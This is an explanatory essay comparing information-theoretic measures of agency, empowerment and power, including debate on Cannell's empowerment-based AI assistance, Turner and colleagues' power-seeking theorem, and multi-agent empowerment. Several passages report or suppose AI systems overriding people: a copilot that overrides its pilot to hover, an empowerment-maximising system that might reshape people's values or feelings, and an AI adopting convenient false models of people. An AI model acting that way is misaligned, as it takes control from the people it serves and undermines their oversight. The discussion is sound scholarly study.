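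Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has semantic information. But suppose we give the simulated agent longer arms, so that it can eat food two cells away. It can now reach all five cells from where it starts, so it no longer needs any information. Its semantic information falls to 0 bits, although it has become more capable. Semantic information measures how much a system depends on information, which is different from how much it can do.

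The measure of semantic information also counts harmful information. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it can have as much semantic information as a normal one, because scrambling what either one senses would change its chances of survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a second quantity that distinguishes the two, the system's viability with its information intact minus its viability with all of it scrambled. This difference is positive for the normal bacterium and negative for the mutant.

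The scientist chooses the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, because a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of its possible states. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46,000,000. But a system can keep its entropy low without remaining the same thing. A rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a process that turned one into the other might not change viability by this measure.

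All three of our systems score 0 bits. A thermostat with scrambled readings would heat the hut at the wrong times, but the thermostat itself would last just as long. If we drew the boundary around the whole hut, and cold could burst its pipes, the readings would affect how long the system lasted, and the score could rise above zero. The machine has no information about its surroundings to scramble. The prisoner knows where the guard is, but his survival doesn't depend on it. A real prisoner also needs to find his food and water, which would raise his score. It would raise his empowerment too, since he could then affect whether he was hungry.

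### How well a goal predicts behaviour

People often have goals that do nothing for their survival. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, puts a number on how much it helps. The calculation has four steps:

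1. Choose a goal, in the form of a utility function U, and a model of how the system's decisions affect it.
2. For each level of success that is possible on average, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from a hopeless pursuer of the goal to a perfect one, without further assumptions about how it behaves.
3. Find the policy in this range that best predicts what the system actually does.
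4. Subtract the score for guessing at random.

For a single decision D among n possible actions, the result is

G(π) = max over q of the average of [log₂ q(D | o) − log₂ (1/n)],

where π is the system's actual policy, o is what it observes, and q runs over the policies from step 2. If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese eight times in ten, the best prediction is that it will do so with a probability of 0.8, which is better than a random guess by 0.28 bits per decision. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always goes away from it, because it is equally predictable from the cheese's position. They accept this, since such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but mention that one could make the second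 mouse's score negative.

They tested the measure on a grid of four by ten cells, where an agent tries to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, and wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they made the agent move at random more often, its score fell towards zero, as expected. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one cell to as many as four. The agent still behaved optimally, but its score for that goal fell because many other policies would also have succeeded. When they instead searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal cells, as it would if those cells were its only goal.

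The thermostat scores 1 bit per minute for the goal of a comfortable hut, the same as the perfect mouse. The machine scores 0 for every goal. The prisoner also scores 0 for the goal of getting out. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. Waiting and trying a door are equally useless to the prisoner, so assuming he wants to get out doesn't help predict which he will do.

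This result is hard to accept, because the obvious explanation of the prisoner's behaviour is that he wants to get out. The calculation uses the real cell, but his behaviour makes sense in the cell he imagines, where a door may be unlocked and the guard would stop him. If we modelled the cell he imagines instead, he could score up to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per decision, the maximum for three actions. But we would then have to find out what he believes, and a modeller who is free to choose an agent's beliefs can make almost any behaviour look goal-directed.

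The same danger arises with the choice of goals, since any system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score if we allow goals about its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider only goals about the effects of those actions. For the same reason, they think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative. They also warn that a low score may only mean that we chose the wrong variables. Calculating the measure also requires access to the environment to try out other policies, and it may be too slow for large systems.

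### Sharing information around the loop

Each of these measures concentrates on one part of the loop between agent and environment. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose one for the whole loop. Let S be what the agent observes, A what it does, and S′ what it observes next. Their measure, bi-predictability, is

P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

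P is the information that the outcome shares with the observation and the action, divided by the sum of the three entropies. For a system that doesn't act, the formula omits the action, A. P then can't exceed ½, because two variables can't share more information than the smaller of their entropies, which is at most half of their sum.

Hafez and colleagues found that P was about 0.48 for a simulated double pendulum, which swings chaotically but obeys fixed laws, and about 0.33 for trained agents controlling a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. They interpret the difference as predictability that an agent gives up in exchange for the ability to act.

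The formula would produce a drop like this even without agency. Suppose we recorded random numbers unrelated to the pendulum, with the same entropy as its state, and called them its "actions". The numerator would stay the same, but the denominator would have three equal terms instead of two, so P would fall from 0.48 to 0.32. The result for the trained agents is therefore weak evidence of a cost of agency. The values also depend on the version of the formula. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) divides by the joint entropy H(S, A, S′), which counts shared information only once. With that denominator, the pendulum's 0.48 would become 0.92.

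There is better evidence that P helps detect when something has gone wrong. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the trained agents in eight ways, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to their observations. A monitor that used P and three related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, while one that used the agents' rewards detected 44%. The first monitor had more chances to raise an alarm because it used four signals instead of one. But P alone also detected disturbances faster than reward did, with a median delay of 74 time windows against 184.

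P does badly as a measure of agency on our three systems. The thermostat scores 0 because it does its job perfectly. The hut is comfortable at the end of every minute, so the outcome has no entropy and has no mutual information with anything else. The prisoner also scores 0 if we use only what he observes, since nothing predicts where the guard will be next. The machine is only a coin toss and a lamp, but it matches the trained agents with a score of ⅓ if S is whether the lamp was on in the previous minute.

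Hafez and colleagues set three conditions for agency rather than treating a high P as a sign of it: the observation must not fully determine the action, the action must affect the outcome, and predicting the outcome must be easier or harder than working back from it to its causes. The thermostat fails the first condition because it always responds to the cold in the same way. The prisoner fails the second because nothing he does has any effect. Only the machine meets all three conditions and so counts as an agent.

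### One scale or several

The scores for the three systems are as follows. They are in bits per minute, except for bi-predictability, which is a fraction.

| | Thermostat | Machine | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (capacity) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Directed information from actual actions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plasticity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Autonomy (Aₘ) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Semantic information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
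| Goal-directedness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bi-predictability | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Each system has the highest score, with no tie, in at least one row. The thermostat is the most goal-directed, the machine's actions are the most informative, and the prisoner is the most autonomous. A single scale of agency would require deciding how much weight to give each row, and those weights can't be derived mathematically. For example, the prisoner has the most agency if only responding to events and determining oneself count, but none if only results count.

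Multiplying the scores would avoid having to choose weights and would fit the idea that an agent needs some of each quality, but the product probably wouldn't measure agency, because perfect reliability would rule it out. Any agent that always responds to the same situation in the same way would score zero, since the directed information from its actions is zero. All three systems would also score zero.

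Some of the disagreement comes from how the measures are built rather than from agency having several sides. The thermostat gets 0 for the influence of its actions because it is predictable, and 0 for bi-predictability because it succeeds. These zeros come from using variation as a stand-in for influence, and a better measure might remove them. The prisoner similarly gets 0 for goal-directedness because his doors are locked, not because he lacks purpose. But the disagreement over whether he has more agency than the thermostat would be hard to remove, because he has more of some sides of agency and less of others.

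Separate scores are also more informative than a single total when something changes. Suppose one guard unlocks a door, and another gives the prisoner a sedative that leaves him lying on his bed. Unlocking the door raises the prisoner's empowerment but leaves his plasticity and autonomy unchanged, at least until he gets out. The sedative reduces his plasticity and autonomy to 0 bits but can't lower his empowerment, which was already 0. If a third guard did both, a single total could stay the same despite these changes.

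## Having options and being able to reach goals

Unlocking a prisoner's cell increases his empowerment whatever is on the other side of the door, but whether it brings him closer to what he wants depends on what is there. Empowerment counts the futures an agent can tell apart, regardless of whether anybody wants them, so a high score could come entirely from futures that are no use to the agent. Some people think this rarely matters in the long run, because nearly every goal requires the same kinds of power.

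### Do all long-run goals need power?

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) makes this argument about AI systems meant to help people. Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find the same things useful for reaching them. A woman who wants to found an orchestra and a woman who wants to cure a disease would both benefit from staying healthy, making friends and getting rich. Cannell concludes that a helpful AI system doesn't need an accurate model of what people value, because it can empower them instead.

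He also puts the claim as a formula. Suppose a person gives each state w the value V(w), and value that comes t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as value now. If γ is 0.5, value ten steps away counts for about a thousandth as much, and if γ is 0.99 it counts for about 90% as much. She wants the course of events with the largest total,

Σ γᵗ V(wₜ).

Cannell claims that, for a wide range of values V, the best plan for this total becomes the same as the best plan for Σ γᵗ P(wₜ) as γ gets close to 1, where P measures her power. If he is right, a very patient person's plans hardly depend on what she wants. He adds that people's values change, so errors build up in predicting what she will want in a century, while power will be useful to her whatever she turns out to want.

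One objection is that people want power in order to use it, and using it often leaves them with less, as when founding an orchestra costs money. Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, argues that an AI system that always wanted people to be powerful later would never want them to spend their power now. It would also have a reason to change them so that they no longer wanted to. For example, if automatically enforced contracts turned out to be a better way to cooperate than trust and friendship, the system might remove people's feelings of trust and friendship. Byrnes wants those feelings to survive even if they make people less powerful.

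Cannell replied that we could build a system to maximise our empowerment in, say, 2048, and its objective would not depend on how we used that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the problem he had raised. Cannell also suggested using a learned model of what people want in the short term, which is why his title includes the word "almost". Byrnes suspected that with a good enough model of what people want, the empowerment part would become unnecessary or even harmful.

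Charlie Steiner raised a similar worry in the comments on Cannell's post. He compared changing values to water running downhill. Many rivers reach the same ocean, and once the water is there, you can't tell where it started. If a system cared only about his power, he might end up with the same goals as anybody else. Cannell answered that a system that increases your ability to reach your long-term goals has no incentive to change them, and that it must keep you recognisably yourself for "your" empowerment to mean anything. Steiner thought the system would try to work around that requirement.

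Another commenter mentioned an experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When its reward gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft near the ground has fewer options. Cannell said the game was too short, and that a pilot with limited fuel and a life to live after landing would land if they wanted long-term empowerment. A longer horizon solves this case but makes the spending problem worse, since there is always a later date to save for. Cannell also accepted that his formula fails for someone who wants to die after a long and full life.

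The reply about 2048 works because it treats power as something a person has at one moment, while what happens next depends on her goals. This supports using empowerment to compare situations, but gives much less support to increasing it indefinitely.

### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more modest version of the convergence claim. They define an agent's power as its average success over many possible goals. A goal here is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. Let V_R(s) be the largest total reward, discounted by γ, that an agent starting in state s could expect to collect. Then

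POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets that state's reward, which averages ½, so its POWER is ½. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the one it chooses, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages ⅔. With n states to choose from, its POWER is n/(n + 1). Like empowerment, POWER increases with the number of options, but it never exceeds 1.

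We can use the same set-up to test Cannell's claim. Suppose Beth has to choose between two doors that lock permanently behind her. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to two rooms that she can move between. If she is very patient, all that matters is which of the three rooms she likes best. If she values the rooms at random, her favourite is on the right two times in three. Going right therefore gives her more power and is best for most goals, consistent with Turner and colleagues' theorem for environments with this kind of structure. But a friend who always sent her right would keep her from her favourite room one time in three, however patient she is. With 99 rooms on the right, this would happen only one time in a hundred. Convergence is therefore a matter of degree, and it is strongest when one choice leaves far more options than the other.

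POWER depends on which goals we average over. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. They also prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards. For a patient agent, POWER therefore mostly reflects choices that are hard to undo.

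### Goals a person could actually reach

POWER, as defined above, assumes that the agent pursues every goal perfectly. Cannell noticed that a similar assumption causes problems for empowerment. Some sequences of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and a calculation that lets you choose any sequence treats that money as already yours. Or suppose a burglar is trying to open a safe with a four-digit code. If we calculate empowerment from the actual state of the safe, he has 1 bit of control over its door, because one of the codes he could type would open it. But if he doesn't know the code and has one try, his chance of success is one in 10,000.

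Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead start from how likely a person would be to reach each goal if she pursued it. In their framework, a goal is a set of states in which it counts as attained. The goal-attainment capability C(s, g) of a person in state s with goal g is

- 1 if the goal is already attained in s,
- 0 if everything has ended without it, and
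- γ times the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′ otherwise.

The average uses a model of what this person would do if g were her goal. Suppose Beth wants to get out through the sticking door, which opens half the time when she pushes, and the guard will take her away after two tries. With γ = 0.9, her capability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if she has one try left, and 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 0.65 if she has both. Without discounting, the second figure would be 0.75, her probability of getting out.

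Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of this rule from six axioms. For instance, capability must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, must be below 1 until she reaches it, and must depend on how capable she will be at the next step. The axioms leave some freedom in how to average and discount, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest version for pragmatic reasons.

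A person's individual power combines her capabilities for all the goals on a list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the goals g.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Seven further axioms lead to this formula, and the main ones do the following:

| What the axioms require | What this forces |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which goal is which, unreachable goals add nothing, and goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect their ranking | Transform each capability in the same way and add up the results |
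| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | The transformation curves upwards |
| Discounting all capabilities equally doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher | The transformation is a power, C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over two unrelated matters is the sum of the two powers | Take the logarithm at the end |

If a person can reach any of k goals with certainty, her individual power is log₂ k, as in the count for Ann and Beth. A person using the lamp button that works nine times in ten has a capability of 0.9 for both "on" and "off". With ζ = 2, her individual power is log₂(0.81 + 0.81) = 0.70 bits.

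The requirement about moving capability to more attainable goals is the most questionable. For example, suppose one drinks machine gives a woman the tea or coffee she requests with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives her nothing, so her capability for each is 0.5. A second machine always gives her tea. If these drinks are her only two goals and ζ = 2, her individual power is −1 bit with the first machine and 0 bits with the second. Her empowerment is 0.5 bits with the first and 0 bits with the second. The second machine therefore scores higher on individual power, even though it leaves her no choice and she would prefer the first if she wanted coffee.

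Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scores symmetric. Individual power is then log₂ k for somebody who can choose any of k outcomes, and −log₂ k if chance alone decides among them with equal probability. They interpret the negative score to mean that nature has all the power. Empowerment is 0 bits both when chance decides and when the outcome is fixed.

For a choice made in one step, where every outcome is a goal and the person chooses rationally, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power with ζ = 1 is never less than empowerment. For the lamp, it is 0.85 bits against 0.53. This need not hold if she makes mistakes. Suppose she reads a menu and is 21 times as likely to order the dish she wants as any other particular dish. With ζ = 2, her scores depend on the length of the menu:

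| Dishes | Chance of ordering the one she wants | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 2.32 | 1.82 |
| 20 | 52.5% | 4.32 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 17.5% | 6.64 | 1.61 |

Empowerment always favours a longer menu, but individual power is highest at 20 dishes, and with 100 it is lower than with five.

Individual power can also distinguish Luke, who is too afraid to go outside, from the neighbour who likes being at home. The neighbour would go out if she wanted to be outside, so her capabilities for "inside" and "outside" are both 1, and she has 1 bit. If Luke could not bring himself to go out even with that goal, his capability for "outside" is 0, and he has 0 bits. This difference comes from the model of what each of them would do with a different goal, so individual power, like the earlier measures, doesn't separate them using behaviour alone.

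### From individual power to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and the course of events that results. If an observer knows that the person has one of N equally likely goals but doesn't know which, goal revelation is the average number of bits the observer learns about the goal by watching what happens. It can't exceed log₂ N, however many courses of events are possible.

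They prove that

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

The directed information here runs from the person's actual actions to the states that follow. Empowerment is the closed-loop version that covers the whole series of states.

The floor exists because success gives a goal away. If the lamp is on, and people usually get the lamp the way they want it, the observer can guess that she wanted it on. Suppose that no course of events satisfies two goals, and let e = 1 − 2^I / N, where I is her individual power. An observer who always guesses the goal that was met will be wrong with a probability of at most e. By a standard result called Fano's inequality, goal revelation is then at least

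log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1).

If e is above (N − 1)/N, the guesses could be worse than chance, and the floor is zero. For the lamp button with ζ = 1, e is 0.1 and the floor is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits. With ζ = 2, the floor drops to 0.30 bits.

The floor applies only when no course of events satisfies two goals. Suppose a shop gives every customer both milk and bread. Customers who want either one always get it, but you can't tell from watching them which they wanted, so they have full capability and zero goal revelation.

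The next link holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. Observers can't learn more about her goal than her actions convey to the world. They may learn less, because some of what she does has nothing to do with her goal. If she tosses a coin to decide which of two paths to take to the shop, her choice of path adds 1 bit of directed information but no goal revelation. If her goal and what she has seen so far completely determine her actions, directed information and goal revelation are equal.

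Her empowerment is the maximum possible directed information, so the directed information from her actual behaviour can't exceed it and may be much lower. For example, someone with four possible goals never needs more than 2 bits to pursue them, even if she could make a thousand different things happen.

For the lamp button with ζ = 1, all four quantities are 0.53 bits. In general, though, a high value for one doesn't guarantee a high value for the ones before it, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give two examples where the difference is extreme.

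### Seven switches and four rooms

In the first example, a person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and a board with seven switches. Her goal is to get into one of the rooms, and she has three steps. An assistant can make either the switches or the doors work, but not both.

If the switches work, she can flip any one of the seven or wait at each of the three steps. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, so her empowerment is 9 bits. But every attempt to enter a room does nothing, so her goal revelation is 0.

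If the doors work, she can enter one of four rooms at step one, two or three, or stay in the hall, which makes 13 possible courses of events, or 3.70 bits. She can reach every goal with certainty, and her goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum with four goals. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would still choose the switches. With ten steps instead of three, the switches would give her 30 bits of empowerment and the doors 5.36.

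The result also holds if only the final state counts. In three steps she can reach 64 arrangements of the switches, or 6 bits, while the working doors let her end up in five places, or 2.32 bits. Real environments are full of details that, like the switches, matter little. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is.

### The rewired machine

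The second example shows that goal revelation can be high even when nobody gets what they want. A drinks machine has buttons for tea and coffee, and delivers the right drink nine times in ten and otherwise nothing. An observer can tell what the user wanted if a drink comes out but learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the wires are swapped, so that the tea button gives coffee and the coffee button gives tea, a user who keeps pressing the button for the drink she wants never gets it. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer her goal from the wrong drink.

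Her empowerment is also 0.9 bits with either wiring. Only the measures based on reaching goals change. Her capabilities fall from 0.9 each to 0, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of goals, and that no statistic that stays the same when we relabel the goals can guarantee that people reach them.

After one wrong drink, she would learn to press the other button, and her capability would return to 0.9. But some rewiring is too complicated to learn. A commenter on Cannell's post imagined a person in front of a box that encrypts whatever she does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each action leads to a different future, so her empowerment is enormous, but she has no idea how to bring about the one she wants. So whether a rewired machine takes away someone's power depends on whether she can work out the new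 wiring.

### How often the measures agree

Both examples are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested the measures on 50,000 random states, divided into 1,000 worlds of 50 states each. In every state, the person has eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each action leads to each outcome with a random probability. All five outcomes are goals. She always takes the action most likely to give her the outcome she wants, and ζ is 1. The averages were:

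| Quantity | Average (bits) |
|---|---|
| Floor from individual power | 0.274 |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 |
| Directed information | 0.497 |
| Empowerment | 0.585 |

The inequalities held in every state, as they must. An observer started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. On average, 1.69 bits remained because the actions were unreliable, and another 0.14 because two goals had the same best action in a third of the states.

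Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then compared which of the 50 states in each world scored highest on each measure. The same state scored highest on empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of worlds, and on goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. The floor rises with individual power, so the same state always scores highest on both. States picked at random would match only 2% of the time, so these measures have a lot in common. When the top states differed, they were usually still ranked close together. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

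However, agreement is more likely in these worlds because every outcome is something the person might want, and there are no useless switches or swapped wires. The average rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the worlds got larger, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Empowerment is probably a reasonable substitute for the ability to reach goals in small worlds where most differences between outcomes matter to somebody, but a poor one where most of them don't.

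### Who chooses the goals?

Individual power avoids both failures, but only because somebody has supplied a list of goals and a model of the person. Whether it ranks working switches above working doors depends entirely on the list. Suppose the person is an artist who might want any pattern on the board, and we add every arrangement of the switches to her goals. If we ignore discounting, her individual power is 6 bits with the switches working and 2.32 bits with the doors working. Counting final states gave the same figures, but now there is a good reason to rank the switches higher.

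Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen or manipulated list of goals can distort the result. A list with fifty goals about food and one about music makes a kitchen look far more empowering than a piano. One of their solutions is to make every possible state a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. But as with empowerment, somebody still has to decide which differences between states the model describes, and a model that records every particle of dust would bring back the problem of the useless switches.

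The model of the person can be wrong too. Capability depends on what she would do if she had goals that she may never have, so there may be no behaviour to check it against. If a modeller wrongly believes that an old man can't use a computer, the calculation will show no loss when somebody takes his computer away. If the modeller overestimates his skill, the calculation will count options he can't use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their floor applies to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. The danger is greater when the modeller gains from a high score. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI system could end up with convenient but false models of people and their goals.

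Even with a perfect model, individual power gives every goal on the list the same weight, so the traveller with 1,024 places to go still gains almost nothing from one more, even if it is the only one she wants to visit. Heitzig and Potham suggest that weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it could fix this. If the new place had half of the total weight, gaining it would add a full bit. Setting the weights would require finding out where she wants to go.

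## Empowerment when several agents share an environment

Where the traveller can go also depends on other people, since one of them might take the last seat on the train. When we calculate her empowerment, we treat their behaviour as part of the environment, like the weather or the timetable. Her empowerment can therefore change when their behaviour changes, even if her body, actions and sensors stay the same.

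The hallway lamp with a switch at each end is a simple example. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose Beth controls one switch and Ann the other, and every minute they both set their switches at the same moment. Beth's empowerment over the lamp depends on what Ann does:

| Ann's switch | Beth's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Always down | 1 |
| Up 10% of the time, at random | 0.53 |
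| Up half the time, at random | 0 |
| Any of these, if Beth sees it before she acts | 1 |

The second row has the same channel as the button that works nine times in ten, because one time in ten the lamp does the opposite of what Beth expects.

Write a for the position of Ann's switch, b for Beth's, and r for whether the lamp is on. If Beth can't see Ann's switch, her channel is

p(r | b) = Σ p(a) p(r | a, b), summed over a.

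Beth's channel includes Ann's policy, p(a), but not Beth's own, because Beth's empowerment is the maximum over all the policies she could have. Capdepuy notes that in this kind of one-step problem, an agent's behaviour can change the other agent's empowerment but not its own.

If neither of them ever touches her switch, each has 1 bit. That makes 2 bits of control over a lamp with only two states, so they can't both use their full bit. To use hers, Beth has to put her switch up half the time, which reduces Ann's empowerment to 0. If Ann does the same, the lamp is on half the time whatever either of them does, and both have 0 bits. Anyone who knows both positions can still predict the lamp perfectly, so together they have 1 bit. The prisoner's rule for choosing doors had the same XOR structure.

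This situation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither woman can do better by changing only her own behaviour, because every policy gives Beth 0 bits while Ann tosses a coin. There are other equilibria too. For example, if Beth tosses a coin and Ann leaves her switch down, Beth's actions convey 1 bit and Ann's convey 0, and Ann can't improve her score by changing her policy. So even if we know that both of them want as much influence as possible, we can't tell who will control the lamp.

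### What to assume about the other agent

The simplest approach is to average over Ann's actual policy, as in the first three rows of the table. This works for predicting what Beth can do if Ann's habits stay the same. It also shows how much Beth gains when Ann changes her habits, although whether Ann has helped her depends on which policy we use as the reference. The average can be badly wrong if Ann reacts to Beth. Suppose Ann watches Beth's hand and always copies her. The lamp then stays off and Beth has no control over it, even if Ann's switch is up only 10% of the time. We need to know how Ann responds to each of Beth's actions, not just how often her switch is up.

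We could instead condition on Ann's action by calculating Beth's contextual empowerment with Ann's switch as the context. The result is 1 bit whatever Ann's policy is. This is right if Beth can see Ann's switch before she acts, but otherwise it counts control she can't use. Ann's empowerment, calculated the same way, is also 1 bit, so adding such scores can exaggerate how much control a group has.

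A security engineer might prefer the worst case, which is the lowest empowerment Beth could have under any policy open to Ann. Here it's 0 bits, because Ann could toss a coin. If something prevented Ann from setting her switch to up more than 30% of the time, the worst case would be 0.12 bits. Calculating it doesn't require knowledge of Ann's habits, but it's usually far too pessimistic. For example, a pedestrian would have almost no empowerment if we assumed that every driver might try to hit her.

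The remaining approach is to treat Ann and Beth as an interference channel, a model engineers developed for pairs of people talking over the same radio frequencies. Each person sends a signal to her own receiver, where the other's signal arrives as noise. We look for a pair of policies in which each is the best response to the other, rather than taking Ann's policy as given. For the lamp, this gives the equilibria described above.

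### Taking turns

Ann and Beth could do better by agreeing to take turns. In even minutes, Ann leaves her switch down and Beth controls the lamp, and in odd minutes they swap. Each then has full control half the time, which averages 0.5 bits. Without a clock or other shared signal, the most they can both convey at once is about 0.21 bits each, which they reach when each has her switch up about 12% of the time.

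Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, proved that such a signal can change how the agents divide their influence, but can't increase the total they contribute beyond what the signal itself contributes. Once we know the signal, any remaining variation in the agents' actions is uncoordinated, so at each tick of the clock they face the same problem as two agents without a clock. Taking turns therefore gives Ann and Beth a total of 1 bit, the same as when Beth used the lamp and Ann left her switch alone.

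Coordination can still increase the control the pair has as a unit. Suppose the lamp is now on if both switches are up, off if both are down, and random if they differ. Acting independently, the pair can convey at most 0.5 bits. If they always move their switches together, they can convey 1 bit, but all of it comes from whatever tells them which way to move. For example, if both obey a landlord who calls out "up" or "down", the landlord controls the lamp.

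Capdepuy and colleagues calculated the effect of coordination for about 1.5 million channels with two agents, two actions per agent and four outcomes. Coordination never more than doubled the pair's capacity. They suspect that this limit is general but haven't proved it.

Agents can get in each other's way without interfering in this sense. In another of their examples, two robots stand side by side on a line and can only move left or right. If they walk into each other, both stay where they are. The four combinations of moves still lead to four different arrangements, so an observer can tell from the robots' positions what each did. The pair's capacity is 2 bits, and coordination doesn't increase it. If the robots can also stand still, walking into each other looks the same as not moving, and coordination raises the pair's capacity from 2.5 to 2.58 bits.

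### When each agent maximises its own empowerment

The lamp has no memory, but people can also put each other into lasting situations with more or fewer options. Capdepuy compares two cases. In the first, Ann and Beth are outside a bathroom that holds one person. While it's empty, each can go in or stay out, so each has 1 bit. If Ann goes in, she still has 1 bit, because she can stay or leave, but Beth can't do anything and has 0. The best arrangement for both is to stay outside. If Ann cares only about her own empowerment, she should go in, because once inside she keeps her bit whatever Beth does.

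In the second case, a well replaces the bathroom. Somebody who climbs in can't get out without help, so she has 0 bits while the person outside has 1. Selfish agents will both stay outside, which is also best for the pair. But if Beth is already in the well, Ann has no reason to help her out, because Ann has 1 bit either way.

Capdepuy also simulated a crowd of 1,000 agents on a 100 by 100 grid. Each agent sensed roughly how many others were around it and moved to the neighbouring cell where it expected the most empowerment over one step. The agents ended up with 0.53 to 0.60 bits, slightly more than the 0.40 bits they had when they moved at random. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of agents, Capdepuy had searched for a single rule that would give them the highest empowerment if they all followed it. The best rule he found arranged them in stripes and gave them 1.38 bits. The agents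 that each maximised their own empowerment did worse partly because they sometimes packed into dense clusters where few could move.

Similar things happened with two agents. In an environment where each agent had more control in a different state, the only equilibrium gave each about 0.06 bits of empowerment, although about 0.15 bits each was possible. In an environment where the same state was better for both, four equilibria gave each agent between 0.16 and 0.50 bits. The best of these was the best possible outcome, but agents that settled on one of the others would have no reason to leave it unless they moved together.

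The most lifelike example was a mountain with six levels. An agent at the top has the most options because it can climb down to any level. An attempt to climb up a level succeeds one time in ten alone and seven times in ten with a partner's help. When Capdepuy improved the two agents' policies in turn, each to increase its own empowerment, the search kept cycling between solutions, such as one with 0.66 bits per agent and one with 1.10. When he maximised the sum of their empowerment, the agents helped each other up and usually reached 1.55 bits each. He suggests that the selfish agents may have failed only because they looked just one step ahead, which is too short a time for an agent to benefit from helping the other.

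These environments are small and artificial, but the bathroom alone shows that it can be bad for a group when each agent maximises its own empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about communicating agents, whose joint empowerment isn't necessarily highest when each maximises its own. Agents can also have high empowerment by exchanging arbitrary messages. If two prisoners tap letters through a wall and each repeats whatever the other taps, each can have log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits of empowerment per letter without telling the other anything useful.

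### Pendulums and flocks

Capdepuy's exhaustive search for equilibria was already impractical on the mountain. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), Shah, Polani and colleagues use the interference channel to handle larger systems with continuous movement. They approximate each agent's influence on every agent's future as a linear channel and treat the other agents' influence as extra noise.

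The toy boat from the water-filling example shows how this works. Suppose Beth's boat is tied to Ann's, and waves add noise with a variance of 1. A unit push by Beth moves her boat by one unit, and a unit push by Ann moves Beth's boat by half a unit. If Beth's pushing budget is p and Ann's is q, Beth's empowerment over her own boat is

½ log₂(1 + p / (1 + q/4)).

With a budget of 1 each, Ann and Beth both have 0.42 bits of empowerment, compared with 0.5 if the boats weren't tied together. If Ann's budget rises to 4, her empowerment rises to 1.04 bits and Beth's falls to 0.29.

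When the agents can push in several directions, the best way for each to split its budget depends on how the others split theirs. Shah and colleagues therefore start with some split for every agent, then use water-filling to find each agent's best split in turn, given the others' current splits. They repeat this until the splits stop changing, which gives a Nash equilibrium.

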